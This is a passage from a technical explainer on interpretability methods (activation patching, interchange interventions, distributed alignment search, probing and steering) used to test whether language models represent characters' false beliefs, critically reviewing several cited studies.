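Suppose we set *Belief* to "shelf" in the base story, where Sally has missed a move from basket to box. The algorithm could never produce this combination by itself from any story. The intervention meets the first condition because it cuts the link between *Belief* and the variables that normally determine it. Rewriting the story so that Sally stays to watch would not count as an intervention on *Belief* by these standards, because the new words would also change *Saw* and might affect the answer in a way unrelated to belief. For instance, the model may have learned that "watches" often precedes the name of an object's latest location. Behavioural tests cannot establish the dependence condition because they can only change the words.

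According to the encyclopedia, a claim of the form "if an intervention set X to *x*, then Y would be *y*" must hold for every such intervention in the relevant circumstances. One switched answer is therefore weak evidence, and researchers need many pairs of stories.

### Activation patching, step by step

A language model is an unusually good subject for this kind of experiment. Nothing outside the network plays the part of the weather, because, as *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) observes, a neural network is a complete causal graph that fully explains how each input becomes an output. In *activation patching*, a researcher uses three runs of the model:

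1. Run the model on the source story and save the activations at one place, such as the residual stream at the final "the" after layer 30.
2. Run it on the base story and record the answer.
3. Run it on the base story again, but overwrite the activations at the chosen place with the saved ones. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered vector.

The researcher compares the answers from the second and third runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the technique, including causal tracing and resample ablation.

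The simplest source for the Sally story is the same story with one alteration: Sally stays and watches. Researchers often measure the patch's effect on the logit difference. Let *m* be the lead of "basket" over "box". Mueller and colleagues define the *indirect effect* of the patched activations as the value of *m* without the patch minus its value with the patch. To compare places in the network, researchers often divide by the largest change they would expect:

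*R = (m_patched − m_base) / (m_source − m_base)*

In an invented example, "basket" leads by 2.3 in the base run and trails by 2.7 in the source run. If it trails by 1.7 after the patch, the indirect effect is 2.3 − (−1.7) = 4.0, and *R* is −4.0 / −5.0 = 0.8, which means the patch has moved the model 80% of the way from one story's answer to the other's.

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) applied this ratio to Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, with replacements at each of its 26 layers and at several token positions. Before any patching, the model had to answer at least 70% of the questions in a category correctly. This check matters because a patch that moves the model from one wrong answer to another provides little evidence of how it gets the Sally stories right.

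By Woodward's conditions, the patch is a nearly ideal intervention *on the vector*. It sets every number in the vector, leaves every other position and every earlier layer alone, and can affect the answer only through the vector. If the answer changes, the vector made a difference to it. An unchanged answer is less conclusive, because another component may have compensated. A changed answer can also mislead if the patch put the network into a state that no story would produce.

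### Fat-handed interventions

Changing the vector may still be a poor way to intervene on Sally's believed location. Philosophers call an intervention *fat-handed* when it changes other causes of the outcome along with its target. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argues that interventions on psychological states are typically fat-handed. An experimenter cannot directly change a single thought and has to rely on instructions, tasks or pictures, which usually change several states together.

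Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, use research on ego depletion, the idea that self-control is a resource that runs down with use, to illustrate the problem. In some experiments, participants had to resist eating delicious food and then did a second task that required self-control. If they did worse, depleted self-control might be the reason, but resisting the food might also have annoyed them or reduced their motivation. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Eronen adds that psychological interventions tend to be "soft", meaning they influence the target state without completely fixing its value. It is also hard to check afterwards what an intervention changed, because psychologists measure states indirectly, through self-reports and behaviour.

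Patching has neither of the last two problems, because the researcher can set the numbers exactly and read all of them. In this respect it is closer to the tools of neuroscience. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) mentions optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons genetically modified to respond to it.

Patching a whole residual vector is almost certainly fat-handed, meaning that it changes more than its target, if the target is the model's representation of Sally's belief. It isn't fat-handed if the target is the vector itself. At the final "the", the residual stream could hold whether Sally saw the move, both places, her name, the question being asked and a first guess at the next word. Patching the vector in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct replaces all 5,120 numbers and everything they hold, and the researcher doesn't know which part represents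 the belief.

Some fat-handedness is harmless. If the representation of Sally's belief consists of certain numbers, changing those numbers in the relevant way also changes the representation, so it is no objection to a patch that it changes both. Eronen and Bringmann distinguish this kind of fat-handedness from the kind that causes problems in psychology. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, a paper on how the parts of a mechanism make up the whole, sensibly suggests that in such cases an intervention that operates on several levels should change exactly one variable on each. A patch that met this standard would change one item at the level of activations and one, say *Belief*, at the level of the algorithm. A whole-vector patch changes one item at the level of activations, but it can easily change several variables at the level of the algorithm.

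Using closely matched stories reduces the problem. If the only difference is that Sally stays to watch, the vector's information about her name or the question should be much the same in both runs, so the patch will barely alter it. But *Saw*, *Belief* and the answer word all differ between the two stories, and changing any one of them would turn "basket" into "box". Identifying which one the patch changed requires stories in which the three changes would produce different answers.

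### What each swap predicts

This is the reason for giving the source story different places. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher patches the network and makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm, then compares the two answers. Each variable in the algorithm makes its own prediction about the base story:

| Copied from the source story | Predicted answer to the base story |
|---|---|
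| Nothing | basket |
| *NewPlace* | basket |
| *OldPlace* | drawer |
| *Saw* | box |
| *Belief* | shelf |
| The answer word | shelf |

Copying *NewPlace* has no effect, because Sally missed the move and so the algorithm doesn't use the new place. Copying *Saw* makes the algorithm treat Sally as having seen the move. It then looks up *NewPlace*, which still has its value from the base story, and answers "box".

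A post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the same procedure with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to their sum. For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the intermediate sum is 4 and the answer is 9. For 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate sum is 9 and the answer is 15. Copying the second sum into the first calculation should give 9 + 5 = 14. If the network outputs 14 when the researcher copies a particular hidden state from the second run into the first, that is evidence that the state holds the sum of the first two numbers.

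Neither 14 nor "box" is the answer to either of the original inputs, which makes them stronger evidence than an output that matches the source input's answer. Suppose we patch the whole residual stream at the final "the", after the last layer. The network computes its logits from this vector alone, so the patched run must give the source story's answer, "shelf". Swapping *Belief* also predicts "shelf", but the patch would produce that answer in any transformer that answers the source story correctly, including one that had memorised the story or picked the right word by a crude rule. At that point the patch may carry only the word "shelf", so the result doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

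Patching all token positions at once, at any layer, has the same defect. Every later layer then receives the same input as in the source run, so the model gives the answer it gave to the source story.

The answer "box" is harder to explain away because the word does not occur in the source story, so the patch cannot have carried it over. The model must have combined information from the source run with information from the base story. Under the algorithm, the source run supplies the fact that Sally saw the move, and the base story supplies the place the marble moved to. In a model like the one Sahin and colleagues studied, where heads in layers 42 to 46 fetch the answer word, one might expect a patch at the final "the" to produce "box" if applied before those layers and "shelf" if applied after them.

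The model could still answer "box" by accident, because the marble really is in the box and a patch that merely disrupted the model's handling of Sally might leave it naming the true location. A second source story, in which Sally misses the move from drawer to shelf, can rule this out. *Saw* is then "no" in both stories, so swapping it should leave the answer at "basket". If the model still answers "box", the patch is probably disrupting the model.

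The table has an awkward feature for anyone interested in belief attribution. The variable that predicts a third answer is *Saw*, which is about what Sally witnessed. *Belief* predicts "shelf", so with these stories it can never be told apart from the answer word. One remedy is to put another step between the belief and the answer. Let the basket in the base story be red and the box blue, and ask what colour the container is in which Sally will look. The answer is "red". The source stories use the same two containers, but there the basket is green and the box is yellow:

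| Source story | Copy *Saw* | Copy *OldPlace* | Copy *Belief* | Copy the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally sees a move from basket to box | blue | red | blue | yellow |
| Sally misses a move from box to basket | red | blue | blue | yellow |

In both source stories Sally thinks the marble is in the box, so copying *Belief* should make the model look up the colour of the box in the *base* story and answer "blue" each time. Copying any other single variable should not produce "blue" in both cases. But a patch that carried *Saw* and *OldPlace* together would, and a whole residual vector might well carry both.

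### Interchange intervention accuracy

Since one swap proves little, researchers make many and count how often the network agrees with the algorithm. The *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is

*IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's predicted answer) / (all swaps)*

The following results are invented. In each of eight swaps, a researcher patches a part of the network that is supposed to hold *Saw*.

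| | Base story | Source story | Predicted | Network's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | misses basket → box | sees drawer → shelf | box | box | yes |
| 2 | misses basket → box | misses drawer → shelf | basket | basket | yes |
| 3 | sees basket → box | misses drawer → shelf | basket | basket | yes |
| 4 | sees basket → box | sees drawer → shelf | box | box | yes |
| 5 | misses jar → tin | sees cup → bowl | tin | jar | no |
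| 6 | misses jar → tin | misses cup → bowl | jar | jar | yes |
| 7 | sees jar → tin | misses cup → bowl | jar | cup | no |
| 8 | sees jar → tin | sees cup → bowl | tin | tin | yes |

The IIA is 6/8, or 75%. In swaps 2, 4, 6 and 8, the two stories have the same value of *Saw*, so the algorithm predicts no change. A patch with no effect would get those four right and score 50%. Of the four swaps that should change the answer, the network got two right. An IIA therefore needs a baseline, and it helps to report separately the results for swaps that should change the answer. The other swaps are still useful because they reveal patches that change the answer regardless of their content.

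The two failures also differ. In swap 5 the answer did not change, which could mean that the patch missed whatever the model uses to represent *Saw*. In swap 7 the model answered "cup", the right answer for the source story. This suggests that the patch transferred a word or a place along with the information about what the character saw.

According to the Stanford AI Lab, a network can answer every test question correctly and still have an imperfect IIA, because it has found a solution that differs from the hypothesised algorithm. A low IIA means that the tested part of the network does not do the job of that variable in that algorithm, though another part, or another algorithm, might fit better. It is not evidence that the model fails at false-belief tasks.

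### When intervening and translating commute

Underneath these methods lies a general account of what it is for a simple algorithm to describe a complicated system correctly. *Causal abstraction* holds between an algorithm H and a network L when the effects of interventions on H match the effects of corresponding interventions on L. Geiger and colleagues state the condition as

*τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))*

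Here *i* is an intervention on the network, and *Run(L_i)* is the full set of values in the network after that intervention. The function *τ* translates those values into values of the algorithm's variables. The function *ω* translates the intervention, so *H_ω(i)* is the algorithm after the corresponding intervention. The equation must hold for every intervention that *ω* covers.

Starting from the untouched network, there are two ways to describe what happens in the algorithm's terms, and the equation requires them to give the same result. Suppose that during the base story, *i* overwrites the part of the network that holds *Saw* with its value from the source story.

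- *Intervene, then translate.* Make the patch, let the network run, and translate the activations. If the hypothesis is right, they translate as *Saw* = yes, *Belief* = box, answer = "box".
- *Translate, then intervene.* Translate the patch as "set *Saw* to yes", make that change in the algorithm, and run it. *Belief* becomes *NewPlace*, which is "box", and so does the answer.

Intervening and translating *commute* when the two routes always agree. The equation covers every variable in the algorithm, so after a swap of *Saw*, the part of the network that stands for *Belief* should also have changed to "box". But IIA usually checks only the final answer. A network could give the right answer after every swap of *Saw* without having a part that stands for *Belief*, if it goes straight from *Saw* to choosing a word. This matters for claims about belief attribution because a high IIA for *Saw*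 does not show that anything in the network plays the role of *Belief*.

The translation rests on an *alignment map*, which matches parts of the network to variables in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues give an example with four numbers as input, where one variable records whether the first two, *x₁* and *x₂*, match. Two units in the network compute the positive part of *x₁ − x₂* and the positive part of *x₂ − x₁*. Both units are zero when the two inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ. The alignment map therefore translates equal unit values as "match" and unequal values as "no match". It ignores which input was larger, just as a map for *Saw* would have to ignore whether the character was Sally or Maxi and whether the character left to fetch water or take a phone call. The network also has a later layer that corresponds to nothing in the algorithm. An abstraction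 may omit such details as long as the remaining variables still respond correctly to interventions.

### Searching for a direction with distributed alignment search

The hard part is finding the right alignment map. The Stanford AI Lab calls the number of candidate alignments astronomical, and a single residual vector in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 2^5120 subsets of numbers that might hold *Saw*. Perhaps none of these subsets is right. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers think networks typically represent concepts by features spread over many units, with each unit contributing to several features. Swapping any set of individual numbers would then move parts of several variables without moving the whole of any one.

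*Distributed alignment search* gets around this by looking for directions in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed recipe for adding up the numbers in the vector, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. The researcher swaps only the vector's value along one or more chosen directions:

*h_new = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base)*

The vectors *h_base* and *h_source* come from the same place in the two runs. The columns of the matrix *Q* are the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Multiplying the difference between the two vectors by *Qᵀ* gives how far apart they are along those directions, and multiplying the result by *Q* turns it back into a vector that the researcher can add.

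In a two-dimensional example, *h_base* is (1, 2), *h_source* is (5, 0), and the chosen direction is (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the base vector has the value 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the source vector has 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.0. The difference is 0.8, so the researcher adds 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64) to the base vector and gets (1.48, 2.64), which has the source's value of 3.0 along the chosen direction. Both of the base vector's numbers have changed, but its value at right angles to the chosen direction, along (−0.8, 0.6), is still 0.4.

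*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that patching single units is a special case of swapping along directions, in which the directions coincide with the network's own axes. Whole-vector patching is the opposite extreme, where the directions cover the entire space.

An optimiser, not the researcher, chooses *Q*. It starts from arbitrary directions, makes swaps on many pairs of stories, and adjusts *Q* step by step so that the network more often gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then computes the IIA on pairs of stories that the optimiser did not use.

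Testing the direction on new pairs of stories is essential because a single direction in Qwen's residual stream has 5,120 adjustable numbers. With only a few hundred pairs to fit, the optimiser might find a direction that produces the predicted answers on those pairs and on no others. The new pairs should also use places, names and wordings that were not in the search. Otherwise a direction that only tracks the word "shelf" could be mistaken for one that represents where Sally thinks her marble is.

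The search makes the intervention less fat-handed. If one direction holds *Saw* and another at right angles to it holds *OldPlace*, a researcher can swap the first and leave the second alone, which a whole-vector patch cannot do. That would resolve the ambiguity in the colour example, where *Saw* and *OldPlace* together could imitate *Belief*. This advantage depends on the map being simple, because a linear map can only pick out combinations already present in the vector, while a flexible enough non-linear map might compute much of the algorithm itself.

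A researcher can also use the search to test rival hypotheses about the same part of the network. For instance, one could train one direction at the final "the" after layer 30 to satisfy the predictions for *Saw* and another to satisfy those for *Belief*, then compare their IIAs on new stories. If the *Saw* direction scored 95% and the *Belief* direction scored no better than a patch with no effect, the model at that point would represent whether Sally saw the move but not yet where she thinks the marble is, at least not in a form that a single direction captures.

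## Reading belief states from activations and steering along them

Distributed alignment search needs a hypothesised algorithm that predicts the result of every swap. Many studies of belief in language models use two simpler methods that don't need one. The researcher trains a probe to read a character's belief from the activations, then pushes the activations along the direction the probe found, which is called *steering*, and checks whether the model's answers change. Probing tests the information condition. Steering gives evidence about the dependence condition, but how much it shows depends on what the push changes.

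### What a linear probe shows

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability:

*P(label is true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))*

Here *x* is the vector of activations, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to fit labelled examples and does not change the language model. The weights define a direction, and the probe's output depends only on how far the activations lie along it. If the probe does better than chance on new examples, a weighted sum is enough to extract the information. The model's own components also start by taking weighted sums, so they could extract it too, but the probe's accuracy does not show that they do.

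A probe can also score well because it has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their probes read grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. In the *control task*, each word in the vocabulary receives a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They defined the probe's *selectivity* as

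*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

If a probe were 95% accurate on nouns and verbs and 90% accurate on random labels, its selectivity would be only five points, and the 95% would mean little. Hewitt and Liang found that on this kind of task linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the random-label control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its random label never changes, so the best way to do the control task is to memorise each word's label. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

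Selectivity says nothing about use. To test that, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. One way to remove a property is to train a probe, scale its weights to length one, and subtract the part of each vector that lies along them:

*x_erased = x − (w·x)w*

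The researcher then trains a new probe on what is left and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered for the model's predictions. So a probe that reads Sally's belief with 95% accuracy is no better evidence that the model uses that information than a probe with 75% accuracy.

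### Noor's oat milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) were among the first to apply both methods to beliefs. Their stories came from BigToM, a dataset that Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues built in 2023 by filling in a causal template. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other.

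Zhu and colleagues added a statement about the milk to the end of each story and gave it two labels, one for whether it is true according to Noor and one for whether it is true according to an all-knowing reader:

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement about the pitcher | True for Noor | True for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | It contains oat milk | yes | no |
| No | It contains almond milk | no | yes |
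| Yes | It contains oat milk | no | no |
| Yes | It contains almond milk | yes | yes |

This is a good design because a probe can't get Noor's label right more than half the time by picking up only what is really in the pitcher, only whether she saw the swap, or only which milk the statement names. It needs a combination of these.

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on the output of every attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct, taken at the last token of the statement. Probes on many heads could predict the reader's label. For the character's label, most probes did no better than chance, but a few in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. When they repeated the training on 100 random splits of the data, the best head for the character's label averaged 78.3%, compared with 97.8% for the reader's. Probes on some heads could also sort the statements into all four rows of the table,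 with an average accuracy of 79%, where guessing would give 25%. DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat showed a similar pattern.

These results meet the information condition fairly well, but the probes read whether Noor would accept a particular statement, which is not quite the same as what she believes. A model might compute whether she would accept a statement only when it is given that statement.

### The direction that decodes and the direction that steers

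Zhu and colleagues then steered the models while they answered multiple-choice questions such as whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk. They chose the heads with the most accurate probes, 16 of them in Mistral, and changed each one's output as the model generated its answer:

*steered output = output + α · s · θ*

The vector *θ* is the chosen direction, *s* is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and *α* sets the steering strength. They compared four directions: a random one; one that raises the probe's confidence that the statement is true for the character; one that lowers the corresponding confidence for the reader; and a *joint direction* from the four-way probe, which points towards "true for the character, false for the reader".

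| Direction | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both right | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Towards the character's belief | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Away from the reader's belief | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
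| Joint | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Steering along the joint direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions, while steering in a random direction had no effect. The improvement therefore depends on the direction, not just on disturbing those heads. Steering also left Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, almost unchanged (57.7% against 57.5%).

The third row is surprising because the direction that decodes the character's belief had almost no effect on the models' answers about that belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the much stronger signal for the reader's perspective may have overpowered it. A direction that decodes well can also steer poorly for a more general reason. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a LessWrong post, discusses the difference between how activations vary and how features are read out of them. Suppose the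 activations consist of two numbers. The first is a belief signal plus an unrelated quantity, such as the length of the story, and the second is the length alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But a change of belief moves the activations along (1, 0). Pushing them along (1, −1) changes the recorded length as well as the belief signal. And if the later layers don't use the first number, changing it won't affect the answer, however well the probe decodes belief.

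The models may still use the character's belief despite the failure of this direction, since they might read it from other heads or in another form. But the probe and steering results can't simply be combined, because the probe for the character's belief identified a state with roughly the right information and no detectable influence, while the joint direction had influence but its content is less certain.

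### A shift towards the less informed answer

DeepSeek's results show why the content of the joint direction is uncertain. Steering raised its accuracy on false-belief questions from 47% to 74%, but it got both versions right in 38% of the stories, compared with 37% without steering and 40% with a random push. By subtraction, the share of stories where DeepSeek was right only in the version where the character misses the change rose from 10% to 36%, and the share where it was right only in the version where she sees it fell from 36% to 25%. A model that is right in just one version has normally given the same answer to both. Steering therefore made DeepSeek say "oat milk" more often, whether or not Noor saw the swap.

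Mistral's improvement is more interesting because the share of stories with both answers right rose from 31% to 58%. A general shift towards one answer could still produce this. Suppose the score for "almond" leads the score for "oat" by 3 when Noor sees the swap and by 1 when she misses it, so the model answers "almond" in both versions. A constant push of 2 towards "oat" changes the leads to 1 and −1, which makes both answers right. The push is the same in every story, so it can't contain information about what Noor saw. Mistral must already have had that information, with too weak an effect on the scores to change the answer. Alternatively, the push may have made later layers, which are nonlinear, respond more strongly to the character's perspective. The accuracies fit both explanations.

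Some of the steered answers suggest that the direction may point to how things used to be. In one story, a power cut turns off a projector without the teacher, Cheng, noticing. Steered Mistral correctly answered that Cheng believes the projector is ready to use, but added "(before the power outage)". Such stray remarks from a 7-billion-parameter model are weak evidence. Asking the steered model what is in the pitcher would be a better test. If it answered that the pitcher really contains oat milk, steering would have changed more than the belief attributed to Noor. None of the three BigToM tasks that Zhu and colleagues used includes this question.

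Other gains may have little to do with beliefs. In at least three of the 33 false-belief answers that steering corrected in Mistral, the unsteered model had stated the right belief but chosen the wrong letter. In one case, it chose option b and then wrote that Juan believes the tomatoes are ripe, which was option a. In those cases, steering made the letter match the sentence.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether steering along the joint direction, learned from statements about beliefs, would affect predictions of what a character will do. In Mistral, it raised accuracy on false-belief action questions from 30% to 40% and the share of stories the model got right in both versions from 26% to 33%. In DeepSeek, the figures rose from 48% to 57% and from 31% to 37%. Steering along a random direction had little or no benefit in either model. On a harder task, in which the model has to infer the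 belief from an action, steering raised Mistral's accuracy by 16 points on false beliefs but lowered it by 18 on true ones.

van Duijn and colleagues take the transfer to other tasks to suggest that the represented beliefs matter causally for behaviour. That is one possible explanation, but a preference for the less informed answer would transfer too, because a character who thinks the milk is oat will also act as though it is. The experiment shows that something in those heads affects the answers. It does not establish the dependence condition, because nobody changed what the model represented Noor as believing from one thing to another. The study also shows little about how a model succeeds unaided. Both models were at or below chance on false beliefs before steering, whereas GPT-4 already scored 98% on the same task.

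### Larger models and better controls

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the work to 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families and probed the residual stream instead of single heads. Even in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, a probe predicted the reader's label with 95% accuracy. Probes for the character's label needed larger models and deeper layers, and reached about 80% accuracy in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions or to chat raised the accuracy of these probes by up to 29 percentage points.

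Bortoletto and colleagues also added the controls that the earlier study lacked. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, and probes restricted to a few of the main directions of variation kept most of their accuracy. They conclude that the probes capture structured belief representations rather than spurious correlations. The controls make it unlikely that the probes had memorised their examples, but they don't rule out spurious correlations. Shuffling the labels destroys every link between activations and labels, including any link through a misleading cue, so a probe that relied on such a cue would also fall to chance.

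Adding ten random tokens before the statement lowered the accuracy of the character probes, as did adding a second statement from another story. Telling the model what Noor believed at the start raised it. The accuracy of the probes for the reader's label hardly fell. A state that represents Noor's belief should survive ten meaningless tokens, so either the state is fragile or the probe is reading it along a direction that does not generalise.

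For steering, Bortoletto and colleagues used *contrastive activation addition*, which needs no probe. The researcher runs the model on each story twice, once followed by a positive example of the desired behaviour and once by a negative one, and averages the differences:

*v = average of (activations with positive completion − activations with negative completion)*

Adding a multiple of *v* to the residual stream improved results far more than Zhu and colleagues' older method did on the same models. The share of stories for which Llama-2-13B-chat answered both belief questions correctly rose from 47% to 91%, compared with 59% for the older method. The same vector raised the share from 38% to 54% for predicting actions and from 31% to 87% for inferring beliefs from actions.

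A model that gives the same answer to both versions of most stories couldn't rise to 91%, so these results are better evidence than DeepSeek's. They are still hard to interpret, for two reasons. First, the vector also improved every model on control stories in which the event changes nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes her drink. Bortoletto and colleagues report this as a sign that steering does no harm, but it also suggests that the vector does something more general than adjust a belief. Second, some of the smaller models' scores look like a preference for one answer letter. Unsteered Llama-2-7B got exactly 44% on all nine measures, and its chat version got 56%, 56% and 55% on the three for belief questions. Two models that always chose opposite letters would produce almost exactly these numbers. The study as a whole meets the information condition and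 shows that the answers depend on the direction added, but it doesn't show that the direction's content is a belief.

### Vectors made from right and wrong answers

This uncertainty is greater when researchers build the vector by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, did this for Gemma-3-4B with equal numbers of true-belief and false-belief stories from BigToM. In such a balanced set, the right answer names the old contents as often as the new ones, and the right answers have their correctness in common. Steering raised the model's accuracy on 1,000 false-belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%, still below the 50% expected by chance with two options. It changed 217 answers from wrong to right, which implies that it changed about 75 from right to wrong. Chulo and Joshi report no results for true beliefs, so a shift in bias could explain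 the whole gain.

They also trained probes for 45 "cognitive actions" and found that steering increased the signals for emotional processes and reduced those for analytical ones. They conclude that emotional processing mediates the improvement, but to show that, they would have had to block the emotional signals and see whether the improvement disappeared. The study does not meet the information condition for beliefs, because none of its probes reads what a character believes and its steering does not isolate a belief.

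Two studies have applied these methods to models that process video. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, made 1,296 short films of two agents moving around a grid with three rooms, where a closed door blocks an agent's view. This let the researchers control exactly what each agent had seen, which is rarely possible with real footage. Their probes separated correct from incorrect examples in many attention heads of the model LLaVA-Next-Video, from the middle layers onwards, and shifting the activations of the most sensitive heads along the probes' directions improved the model's answers. But an example counted as incorrect if it had either the wrong perspective or the wrong conclusion. The probes therefore provide some evidence for the information condition, but their labels mix an agent's belief with the correctness of the answer, and the steering has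 the same problem because it uses the probes' directions.

In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a model's answers to questions about first-person videos of everyday life, covering the camera wearer's goals, beliefs and next actions. They steered the model in two ways. The first used the difference between ordinary frames and frames subtly altered to mislead the model, and it increased attention to the picture. The second moved the activations for wrong answers towards those for right ones. Together they substantially improved performance. Greater attention to the picture could account for part of the improvement, and neither intervention targets the content of a belief, so the study tests neither condition for belief-attributing states. It does bear on breadth, because the activations that distinguished right from wrong answers differed between the goal, belief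 and action questions, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found similar directions across their three text tasks.

### Steering that changes a predicted step

Steering is more informative when researchers predict its effect on a particular step. Sahin and colleagues took the average difference between false-belief and true-belief trials at the final token after layer 41 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, just before the 26 heads that retrieve the answer. When they subtracted this difference in false-belief stories, the heads attended more to the object's current location than to its old one. Adding it in true-belief stories had the reverse effect. This comes much closer to meeting the dependence condition, because the intervention works in both directions and through a known mechanism. However, it shows dependence on whatever distinguishes the two kinds of trial, which may not be belief. Directions taken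 from tasks about photographs or code, where nobody has a belief, are therefore a useful comparison.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, swapped parts of the activations between stories instead of applying a constant push. They told models that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is red, then asked about her belief or about the cup. They used distributed alignment search to look for small sets of directions to swap, and in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B they found one set that holds a colour. Copying its contents from a story where the colour is red into one where it is blue changes the model's answer about Anna to "red". The dependence condition requires this specific change, and a fixed preference for the less informed answer could not produce it.

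But the same swap also changed answers about the *real* colour, with 89% to 95% of the effect. So the set encodes a colour but not whether it is the one Anna believes or the actual one. A second set of directions, at the position of the question, determines which of the two the model reports. Swapping this second set changed an answer about Anna's belief to the true colour from the *same* story, not the other story's colour, much as swapping *Saw* in the Sally story should produce "box". Steele and colleagues also erased these directions during ordinary runs and report that the models rely on them.

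Their study therefore meets the dependence condition for two states, a stored colour and a switch between perspectives. Neither state alone has the content "Anna believes the cup is blue". If anything in these models has that content, it is the combination of the two. A probe could successfully read Anna's belief from one vector without revealing that the model uses two separate states.

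## Interchange interventions on a model tracking two characters' beliefs

The two-state account from Steele and colleagues extends work by Prakash and colleagues, who traced how a model gets from a short story to an answer about what a character believes. They wrote down an algorithm, predicted how each swap of activations would change the answer, and checked the predictions layer by layer. This tests the dependence condition much more directly than steering does.

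### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

Interchange interventions need pairs of stories that differ in one controlled way, and many existing stories stop making sense when edited. In one story from the BigToM dataset, opening a gate causes a flood. If the gate stays shut, the rest of the story is unintelligible. Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote their own dataset, CausalToM. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

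Under the rules in the prompt, characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and the answer should be "unknown" when the character has no belief about the container. The right answer is therefore "beer" for Bob and the bottle, and "unknown" for Bob and the cup. Some versions add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, which makes "coffee" the right answer for Bob and the cup. The researchers filled in four templates from lists of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents.

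Only three of the 15 models tested answered more than 80% of the questions correctly both with and without the sentences about who can see whom. These were Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The main analysis uses Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers and scored 95% without those sentences and 92% with them. Each experiment used 80 samples that the model had answered correctly.

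### Numbering the things in a story

To answer these questions, a model has to associate Bob with the bottle and the beer, and Carla with the cup and the coffee, which researchers call *binding*. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding with texts about, for instance, a green square and a blue circle. They found that models attach matching vectors, called binding IDs, to each thing and its attribute. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reported that models track the right entity by its position, and that further training on mathematics improves this mechanism without replacing it.

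Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in the activations that records the order in which a text mentions things. They gave Llama-2-7B lists of seven boxes and their contents. One list began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and they asked the model what Box Z contained. When they moved the activations for "Z" one step along this direction, the model answered that the box contained the stone. When they moved them two steps, it answered that the box contained the map. Further steps sometimes skipped or repeated an object.

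Dai and colleagues call a thing's place in this order its *ordering ID*. In the restaurant story, Bob is character 1, the bottle is container 1 and beer is drink 1, while Carla is character 2, the cup is container 2 and coffee is drink 2. The ID does not depend on the name, so Carla would be character 1 if the story mentioned her before Bob.

### How a lookback works

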